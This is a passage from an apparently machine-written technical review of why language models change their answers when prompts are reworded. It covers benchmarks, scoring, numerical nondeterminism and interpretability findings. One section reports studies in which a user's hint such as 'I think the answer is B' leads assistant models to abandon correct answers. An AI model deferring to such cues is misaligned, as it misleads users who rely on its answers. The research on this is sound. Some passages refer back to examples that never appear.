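Sclar and colleagues varied only details of the prompt's format, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with one or more worked examples in the prompt. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of Llama 2. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

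The largest spread, 76 points, came from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still cites this figure, but it is about ten times the median spread.

More recent models are steadier on average, though none is immune. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and gave them to two commercial models from 2025 and several open-weight ones. The alterations fell into four groups:

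- damaged words, such as typing errors, missing short words and split or merged words
- padding, such as extra quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful alteration in each group, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
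|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

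These are worst cases within each group, so a typical alteration does less harm. Paraphrasing hardly affected any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by using more standard language, so human paraphrases might do more harm. Combining alterations did much more harm than making one. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by about 45 per cent.

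The researchers also divided the variation in each model's results into two parts. If q is the share of prompt variants under which the model gets a question right, then

total variance = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q)

The last term measures sensitivity to the prompt, and it is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

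Prompts can account for more than half of the variance even when most answers stay the same. Suppose a model gets eight questions in ten right under every prompt variant and the other two right under half of the variants. The total variance is 0.09, of which 0.05, or 56 per cent, comes from the prompts.

The order and labels of the options also affect models' answers. Vipul Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that reordering the options can lower accuracy on MMLU. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which GPT models' preferences often reversed when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Such reversals make it doubtful that the original answers measured a moral preference.

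### Scale, instruction tuning and reasoning

Larger models are usually less sensitive, but not always. In Brittlebench, the average loss for Llama 3.1 halves between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but Qwen3 8B does worse than Qwen3 4B. The loss from damaged words falls only slightly with size in both families. Results on tests with images are also mixed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the variation between prompt formats fell from 7.1 to 2.6 points in a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL but rose from 3.9 to 5.9 points in a larger Gemma 3.

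The most systematic evidence that scale helps comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who compared 50 open models. They split the score for the right answer into contributions from sets of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" jointly contribute the meaning "beginner". If a contribution is a under one prompt template and b under another, its relative change is

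|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

The measure of change is 0 if the contribution stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it changes sign. Although the templates differed only in details such as capitals and separators, the average change ranged from 1.27 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 in Mistral-7B. Most of the larger contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

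By this measure, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones within each model family. Almost all models were also less sensitive after instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses). Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity substantially, and further examples helped less.

Sclar and colleagues had found that large spreads remained even with larger models, instruction tuning and worked examples. The two results are compatible, because a factor can reduce sensitivity without eliminating it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a large instruction-tuned model.

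Qin and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest that changing the template sends the prompt to different experts. If so, the context would determine which of several separate parts of the network is used, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing because the models also differ in their training.

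Writing out reasoning before answering improves accuracy more than it improves stability. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on three kinds of damaged wording. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the damaged wording still lowered accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning. The damage also lowered the quality of the written reasoning. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning throughout, so it might lose less accuracy with more.

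### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can appear unstable because the marking is too rigid. If it answers "Rome" to one prompt and "the Italian capital" to another, a program that looks for the exact word "Rome" will mark the second answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way.

They gave seven models six tests, each under 12 prompt templates, and marked the answers both with conventional automatic scoring and by asking a second language model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open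 models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Better rules can also keep the variation low. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results varied about as little as the judge's.

For their main results, Sclar and colleagues checked which of the valid options had the highest probability, rather than relying on exact wording. Hua and colleagues consider this unreliable too, because a model's ranking of the options may differ from what it would write. A model that would begin with "The answer is" gives little probability to any of the bare letters "A" to "D", and the order of such small probabilities may depend heavily on the format.

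To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same all 12 times for 73 per cent of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates hardly matter. The models got the other 27 per cent right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this share was 48 per cent. Average accuracy can still stay nearly constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in Model A.

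Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the variation in average accuracy, but not all of the changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format, but did not test the typing errors that were among the most harmful changes in Brittlebench. Scoring could still explain some of the Brittlebench losses. For example, extra quotation marks may have led Llama 3.1 8B to answer in an unexpected form. Scoring is less likely to explain the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost more accuracy to damaged words than to padding.

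### Sensitivity in medical questions

Large changes in accuracy would matter most where people act on the answers. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) tested GPT-5 and two medical models on cancer staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread and helps determine its treatment. They made 355 systematic changes to cases that physicians had checked. Changing the prompt format alone shifted staging accuracy by more than 50 per cent, and the models sometimes gave a definite stage when the case did not contain enough information for one. This shift is comparable to the 65-point range that nearly disappeared when Hua and colleagues changed the scoring, so it is important to know whether the stage itself changed or only how the model expressed it.

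Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that leading models change their answers on medical tests after trivial edits to the prompt, and that they often answer correctly even without the image a question depends on. A model that relies on superficial clues could well give a different answer when those clues change.

Decisions have been more stable in other medical tasks. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 100 cases of gastrointestinal cancer and asked it to answer as various specialists or as a panel. The role affected the style of the answers but not the structure of the decisions. This does not contradict Modi and colleagues, because assigning a role differs from altering the format. It does show that a prompt can change a model's language a good deal without changing its recommendation.

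### Answers that were nearly tied

An answer with a margin near zero will flip under almost any disturbance that favours its rival. Suppose rewordings shift the margin by normally distributed random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Even in a network with no duplicate parts, an answer with a margin of 0.1 would then flip in 46 per cent of rewordings, one with a margin of 1 in 16 per cent, and one with a margin of 3 in about one in 740.

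Larger margins could therefore make larger models' answers more stable, even when rewording shifts the margin as much as it does in a small model. Small margins may also explain the reversals on moral dilemmas, where neither option is clearly right.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the same prompt in which two candidates for the next word were nearly tied. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the model chose a different word and the rest of the answer changed. The difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, had changed by only about 0.125.

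In BF16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two logits were in that range, the smallest possible rounding difference in one of them was enough to create the tie.

### Identical prompts with different outputs

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes second, each small number is lost to rounding, and the total stays at 1.0.

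The batch size can change the order of addition because it determines how the hardware divides long sums into blocks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Before Horace He and collaborators published their explanation on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog in September 2025, many engineers had blamed varying outputs on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes their point that language models usually run without the operation that makes results depend on finishing order. The main cause is instead that the batch size keeps changing with the number of other users.

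According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an account of this work by the software company Morph, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Adding numbers in the same order for every batch size made all the outputs match, but full determinism raised the running cost by about 34 per cent.

These differences can change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of batch size, number of processors and processor type, always choosing the most probable token. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, which uses 32 bits per number. AIME has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Two models that do not produce long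 reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME. A long chain of reasoning has more tokens at which a near-tie can occur, and everything after the first different token may change.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close these ties are. They ran the same prompts in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, and found that between 49 and 100 per cent of the outputs differed, depending on the model and test. In a small Llama-style model, the median margin where outputs first diverged was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 divergences were exact ties. The median margin in comparable outputs that agreed was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the two groups.

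Du and colleagues then recalculated only the final scores in FP32, and only for the roughly 1% of tokens where the margin was below 0.001. This raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. But using FP32 in more of the network made the outputs agree less often.

Different text often leads to the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote computer programs, only 26 per cent were identical in the two formats, but 98 per cent had the same outcome when run. On 19 per cent of school arithmetic problems, however, changing the number format changed whether the model's final answer was right. That is not far below the 27 per cent of questions on which Hua and colleagues saw a change across 12 different prompts, although the models and tests differ.

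Researchers studying prompt sensitivity can therefore mistake numerical noise for an effect of wording, especially if they run each prompt only once, so Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper limit. A better control is to run each wording several times at different batch sizes. If answers differ as often between runs of the same wording as between different wordings, the experiment gives no evidence that wording matters.

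## What changes inside a language model when a prompt is reworded

When a rewording flips an answer, the model may have used a different circuit, used the same circuit with a weaker signal, or begun a second task that competes with the first. Switching circuits requires the model to have more than one way of doing the task, which is a form of redundancy. A weaker signal or a competing task could flip the answer even in a network with no duplicate parts. As *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) notes, most findings about paraphrases still describe only model outputs, but a few recent studies have looked inside the models.

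It is easy to confuse these causes. Suppose the margin for the right answer is

m = 3s − 2c

where s is the strength of the signal for the intended task and c is the strength of a competing one. Under the original wording, s is 1 and c is 0.5, so the margin is 2. A rewording that cuts s to 0.3 lowers the margin to −0.1, and a rewording that raises c to 1.6 lowers it to −0.2. When the competitor is to blame, raising s to 1.1 still restores the right answer, although s was never too weak. Repairing an answer by strengthening the task signal is therefore poor evidence that a weak signal caused the error. If the model switches circuits, the formula itself changes, as in the earlier example of the travel and history routes.

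### Instructions and examples

Replacing an instruction with examples is one of the largest changes a user can make to a prompt. To get "Cairo", a user can ask for the capital of Egypt, or list a few countries with their capitals and end with "Egypt". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the model uses the same attention heads to identify the task in both cases.

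They used function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. Adding a function vector to the residual stream makes a model perform a task that the prompt does not mention. To build one from examples, the researcher first averages each head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answers correctly. The next step uses prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer reveal the task. The researcher inserts one head's average at a time and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. The function vector for task t is then

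v_t = Σ ā_j, summing over the 20 heads with the largest effects

where ā_j is head j's average output on that task. For instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the shuffled examples with unrelated text of about the same probability. The resulting vectors worked, raising accuracy on questions without instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models.

The models relied on mostly different heads for the two prompting styles. The top 20 heads for each style had only four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average.

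Partly different sets of heads can start the same task, which is evidence of degeneracy but weaker evidence that degeneracy makes answers unstable. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, with no sign of interference. Some of the gain may come from a stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. Rewording an instruction is also a much smaller change than replacing it with examples. When Davidson and colleagues compared short instructions with longer ones, the top heads hardly changed.

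### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked instead for what the two styles have in common. They studied 13 models from three families on 17 simple tasks, such as translating a word, making it plural or naming a country's capital. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When asked for the antonyms of the same set of words, Llama-3.1-8B was about four times as accurate with the best prompt as with the worst.

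Yang and colleagues compared a head's output with the stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final residual stream, to find out what the head contributes. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, the closest tokens described the task instead of giving the answer. One such head, in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced "cities" and "towns" for "The capital city of Japan is". It did the same when the prompt listed England with London and Korea with Seoul before ending in "Japan". When the task was to name a product's manufacturer, the same head produced "companies".

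On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. This figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly, and the criterion for a lexical task head was loose. A head qualified if, on at least a tenth of the prompts, one of its top ten tokens matched a word on a list for the task.

A patching experiment gives better evidence that the heads carry much the same task signal in both styles. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, multiplied the averages by a chosen factor, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only a country's name. The model then named the capital more often, and the improvement was similar whether the averages came from examples or from any of several instruction wordings. Averages from the same heads during a related task, naming the country's currency, did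 not have this effect.

This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' result, because the lexical task heads are largely different from the function-vector heads. A model seems to represent a task in at least two ways, one mostly shared between the two prompting styles and one mostly specific to each. The lexical task heads could account for 10 to 90 per cent of task performance, depending on the task, so something else must explain most of the performance on some tasks.

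### A weaker signal in the same heads

Yang and colleagues then found that prompts that led to right answers activated more of the lexical task heads, and drew larger outputs from them, than prompts that led to wrong answers. Adding examples to a prompt increased both the number of active heads and the size of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, at least one of these measures rose with accuracy.

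They also tried to repair failed prompts by replacing the lexical task heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts, again multiplied by a factor. Some of the answers became correct. The intervention also affected a separate group of heads, called retrieval heads, whose outputs name the answer, such as "Tokyo". More of these heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. The lexical task heads therefore seem to help select which fact about Japan the model retrieves.

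A factor of 1 gives the heads the average output they have on a successful prompt. Larger factors push them above that average, and a large enough factor can make the model perform a task that the prompt did not request. In a test on programming problems, multiplying the outputs of the "Python" heads by 6 made the model write Python in the middle of a JavaScript problem. Multiplying them by 10 made it repeat the word "Python". A high factor may therefore repair an error by overpowering a cause other than a weak signal, like raising s to 1.1 in the formula above. The correlations make it plausible that a weak signal causes some failures, but the repairs do not show how many.

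The redundancy in these results seems to help the model. Several heads represent the same task and their outputs add up, so they work somewhat like copies, and failures occurred when fewer of them were active. But a poor prompt weakens many of them at once, and extra copies would do little to reduce an error they all share.

### Prompts that suggest two tasks

Some failures occurred when an example in the prompt also fit a second task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then ended with the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was the manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, so that example fits either task. Ambiguous prompts like this one activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more than prompts without such an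 example.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with numbers. The model saw pairs of numbers, each with one number selected, and had to work out the rule. When the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it correctly chose the even number from new pairs 94 per cent of the time. When the second example was [4, 3] → 4 instead, accuracy fell to zero.

Reversing two numbers changes the meaning of the examples as well as their format. With [4, 3] → 4, "choose the first number" fits both examples as well as "choose the even number" does, so a model that chooses the first number has made a reasonable guess. The experiment therefore shows how competition between tasks can decide an answer, but it gives little evidence of how often harmless rewording causes such competition. Yang and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory. They measured the rival heads' activity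 but did not remove those heads to test whether the intended answer returned. The competing tasks are also different functions, so the experiment does not involve redundancy.

### Cues toward a wrong answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did intervene on the competitor. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The cue could be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake record that the model had already chosen B, an irrelevant fact about option B, or an earlier copy of the question with B marked as correct. Assistant models switched away from between 4 and 98 per cent of their right answers, depending on the model and the cue.

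The researchers reset individual attention heads at the last token to their outputs without the cue and ranked the heads by how many correct answers this restored. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, resetting the top eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the flips on test questions, pooled over the four types of cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. Heads chosen using some cues also reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the flips caused by other cues in the two models tested. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect came from more heads.

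This is close to the test proposed at the outset, which was to remove the route that favours the wrong answer. The result supports competing routes, but not duplicated ones, as a cause of flips. Four biases that researchers usually treat as separate relied largely on the same few heads, which is nearly the opposite of fracture. However, the inserted outputs came from runs in which the model chose the right answer, so they may have added support for that answer as well as removing the cue's influence. The circuit also played only a modest role when models answered in free text.

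A cue adds a claim to the prompt, so it is more than a rewording. But in one experiment, Gupta and colleagues changed only the format of some irrelevant text. They placed the same eight ordinary exchanges before the question, either as a dialogue or as plain question-and-answer pairs that did not mark who was speaking. They tested the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and looked at questions it answered correctly after both versions when there was no cue. Adding a cue flipped 46 per cent of these answers after the dialogue and none after the plain text. For Gemma-2-2b, the figures were 17 per cent and none. Formatting can therefore affect how strongly a model uses a route it already has.

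Training can do the same. Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama model on about 200 general assistant examples, none containing cues, made it follow cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. In two other models, the final stage of reinforcement learning increased sensitivity to cues. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. For cues that suggested an answer, the swap moved each version's sensitivity 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's. But copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for the cue-following heads into an assistant model barely changed how often the assistant model followed cues. The difference therefore seems to come more from the input to these heads than from the heads themselves.

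Small margins explain only part of the effect. The margin without a cue predicted which answers would flip with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, and artificially raising a model's confidence did not reliably prevent flips. Cutting Gemma-2-2b's attention to the suggestion to a tenth of its normal level worked better, removing 75 per cent of the flips the suggestion had added. But when the suggestion was correct, the same change removed 76 per cent of the accuracy the suggestion had added.

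### Prompt families in the Mary and John task

A model may also reach the same answer in different ways, without any competition between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the Mary and John task, instead of averaging over many prompts (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026).

Their method starts from how an attention head chooses where to attend. Before conversion into weights, the score between two positions is a sum over channels:

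score = Σ σ_k (u_k · x_d)(v_k · x_s), summing over channels k

Here x_d is the residual stream at the position receiving information, and x_s is the stream at the position it might attend to. The directions u_k and v_k define a channel, and σ_k is its strength. Each stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to each channel. They call each contribution a signal. They remove the most influential signals one at a time until the head no longer attends to the word in question, then repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals. The signals they removed are the edges of the circuit.

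The prompts named the person who receives the drink either first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"), and followed 15 templates with slightly different wording. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, and the template made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into more and smaller groups, based on the wording. Two models that do the same task can therefore respond internally to different aspects of a prompt.

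Different edges need not mean different functions, as the earlier work on phantom specialisation showed. Franco and colleagues strengthened their evidence by also comparing the signals that reached the same head. One of GPT-2's name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output, received signals that pointed in partly opposite directions for the two name orders. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. The mark was no use when the right name came first, and the circuit relied on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63 per cent of GPT-2's signals had a description that passed a statistical check.

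The result does involve a form of redundancy, since GPT-2 has more than one way to find the right name, and the different ways use the same final step. But these mechanisms are closer to fracture than to backups, because one that looks for the second name cannot take over when the right name comes first. The study cannot show whether this fracture causes errors, because Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly. To find out, they would have to trace prompts that a model answered wrongly and test whether it had used a mechanism unsuited to the sentence.

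They also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used the same heads and layers in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then, within each template, by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and differences in grammar was 0.83, although four languages give only six pairs to compare. Counting shared components would have missed the differences in signals. Yang and colleagues' 73 per cent overlap is such a count, but their patching experiment also tested what the heads pass on.

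### How far apart two wordings are inside the model

Internal differences matter for stability only if they reach the output. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived a limit on how much they can do so. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's internal states at some layer under two wordings, and let p(h) be the probability it then gives to the right answer. For a small difference Δh = h₁ − h₀, the change in log probability is approximately

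Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient of log p at h₀. It points in the direction that raises log p fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. The dot product equals ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors and the double bars denote length. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1,

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

Two wordings are sure to give similar probabilities if the states are close together or the output is insensitive to the state.

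The change can be small even when the limit is high. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 70 apart. The limit is then 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. If Δh points in a typical random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the actual change is about 7/64, or 0.11, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.12. The formula is also an approximation for small differences, so over long distances the change can exceed the limit.

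Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a question rose from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier whose layers mostly drew images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, and that this is why the models are sensitive to wording.

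The distances in the two models can't be compared directly, because Liu and Chu scaled every vector in the image classifier to length 1 before measuring, so no distance could exceed 2. The distances of about 70 in the language model must come from unscaled vectors, and the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds to it. This growth can increase the distance between two vectors even if the angle between them stays the same. At an angle of 20 degrees, two vectors of length 10 are 3.5 apart, and two vectors of length 200 are 69 apart.

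The stream's growth alone probably does not explain the rising limit. Later layers rescale the stream before they use it, so when the stream doubles in length, the gradient should roughly halve and the product should stay level. But Liu and Chu found that the product rose in all 11 models. The angle between the two states may have widened, or the output may have become more sensitive to a given change in angle. Measuring the angle at each layer would help separate these possibilities.

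Some of the distance may also be appropriate. Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. Others end after the last option, where a new line or "The answer is" would be just as natural. A model that follows both formats well should give the letter a different probability in each. Liu and Chu also found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the right answer's logit than the question did. This finding has the same problem, because a template that raises the logits of all four letters equally changes the right answer's logit without changing which answer the model chooses.

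Their method is more useful for showing which edits disturb a model most. In most cases, typing errors moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then by paraphrases. Damaged words also did more harm than paraphrases in the behavioural tests on recent models, probably because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

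### Making two internal states equal

Liu and Chu also tested whether the distance between the states causes the difference in output. They patched the state from a second wording into a run on the first, at a chosen layer, and compared the result with an ordinary run on the second. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer normally differed by 2.49 between wordings, a factor of 12 in probability. Patching a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, patching halfway reduced it to 1.06, and patching three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference shrank in every model, and it shrank more when they patched deeper layers.

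The result of this test was almost guaranteed. If the researchers had copied the state at every token of the prompt, the remaining layers would have repeated the second run exactly and the difference would have been zero. Some difference remained, so they presumably copied only part of the state, perhaps at the last token, and later attention heads still drew information from the first wording at other positions. Copying at a deeper layer leaves fewer layers to bring in that information. A partial copy could in principle have made the outputs less alike by combining incompatible states, but the test mainly shows that a state taken from the second wording leads to an output like that of the second wording.

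A more informative experiment would change the distance without copying the second state. For example, it could move the first state by the same distance in a random direction, or remove only the part of Δh that the gradient predicts to be harmless. If distance were the cause, both changes should have an effect.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses a test with a related weakness to study system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It takes the five layers whose activations the system prompt changed most and replaces those activations with ones from a run without the prompt. It then does the same for the five layers changed least. Replacing activations that are nearly the same in both runs will do almost nothing, so the most-changed layers are likely to show the larger effect whatever their role.

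Neither of these methods tests for redundancy. The inequality holds whether a network has many copies of each feature or no duplicates. To show that redundancy matters here, researchers would have to demonstrate that copies change the size of the gradient or the direction of Δh.

### One extra word after a question

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a much simpler change by adding a single word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to the end of a question. They gave seven models 900 questions on science, arithmetic and general knowledge and allowed only one token for each answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

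| Model | No added word | Polite word | Random word | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

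Random words lowered accuracy in every model, though not significantly in Llama 3.2 1B. In most models they lowered it at least as much as highly toxic words did, so the tone of the added word cannot be the main cause. An extra word after the question may make it less clear that an answer should come next. When models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, which suggests that limiting answers to one token caused much of the drop.

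The researchers then examined three small open models, two of which are in the table. They used transcoders, networks that re-express the computation of MLP layers as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each question, they measured how much each feature's activation varied across the added words. They labelled the least variable quarter of features "core nodes" and the most variable quarter "variant nodes". On the science questions, highly toxic words raised the average activation of variant nodes by 163 per cent and their influence on the output by 70 per cent. The activation of core nodes fell by 39 per cent and their influence by 24 per cent.

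Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words redirect computation from stable reasoning to pathways that are sensitive to the prompt. But much of the contrast between core and variant nodes follows from how they chose the nodes. A feature for "banana" is inactive until someone adds the word "banana", so its activation varies widely and it counts as a variant node. The most active features often corresponded to the added word, so a rise in their activation may reflect only the word's presence in the prompt. Changes in influence are more informative because influence wasn't used to select the nodes, but they were less consistent. On the general-knowledge questions, the influence of variant nodes changed less than that of core nodes.

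The label "core" is also doubtful. Low variation does not show that a feature helps to answer the question, and the average activation of core nodes fell about as much for polite words as for highly toxic ones. All the changes were small compared with the variation between nodes, and the researchers did not switch any nodes off to see whether accuracy recovered. The study is therefore not evidence that redundancy lowered accuracy. Its results are consistent with interference, if the feature for the added word overlapped with those needed for the answer, but also with a weaker signal for the task of answering. Applying the interference test proposed earlier to the added word's features would help to distinguish these explanations.

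### One instruction in five wordings

The closest look at ordinary rewording comes from a very small experiment in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026). It used five wordings of an instruction to count a repeated token. The right answer was 10, but the model, Llama-3.2-3B, tends to answer 14, and an MLP in layer 26 had appeared to write that wrong number. The table compares the leading number in the residual stream just before this layer with the model's answer.

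| Wording | Leading number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 |

The right number was leading before layer 26 with both the original wording and the "how many" wording, but only "how many" produced the right answer. The MLP in that layer pushed in the same direction both times, contributing 1.75 for the original wording and 1.06 for "how many". The "tally" wording produced the right answer even though the wrong number was leading before the layer. The paper concludes that the trigger for the wrong answer lies before layer 26, and it does not propose a single mechanism for all five wordings.

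None of the three explanations fits all five rows easily. A stronger competing push could explain why the original wording fails and "how many" succeeds, but "tally" must reach the right answer some other way, perhaps through a correction in the last layers. The table also shows which number leads but not by how much, and the same push from layer 26 would overturn a narrow lead but not a wide one. Recording the margin between 10 and 14 at each layer would show whether the wordings had diverged before the leading number changed. Patching individual heads and MLPs between the original and "how many" wordings could then show whether the model uses different routes for the two.

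## What happens to stability when redundancy is increased or reduced

Several common techniques may change how redundant a network is, so they can be used to test whether redundancy affects stability. However, engineers mostly use them to make models more efficient or more accurate, and each technique also changes something besides redundancy.

| Technique | Likely effect on redundancy | What else it changes |
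|---|---|---|
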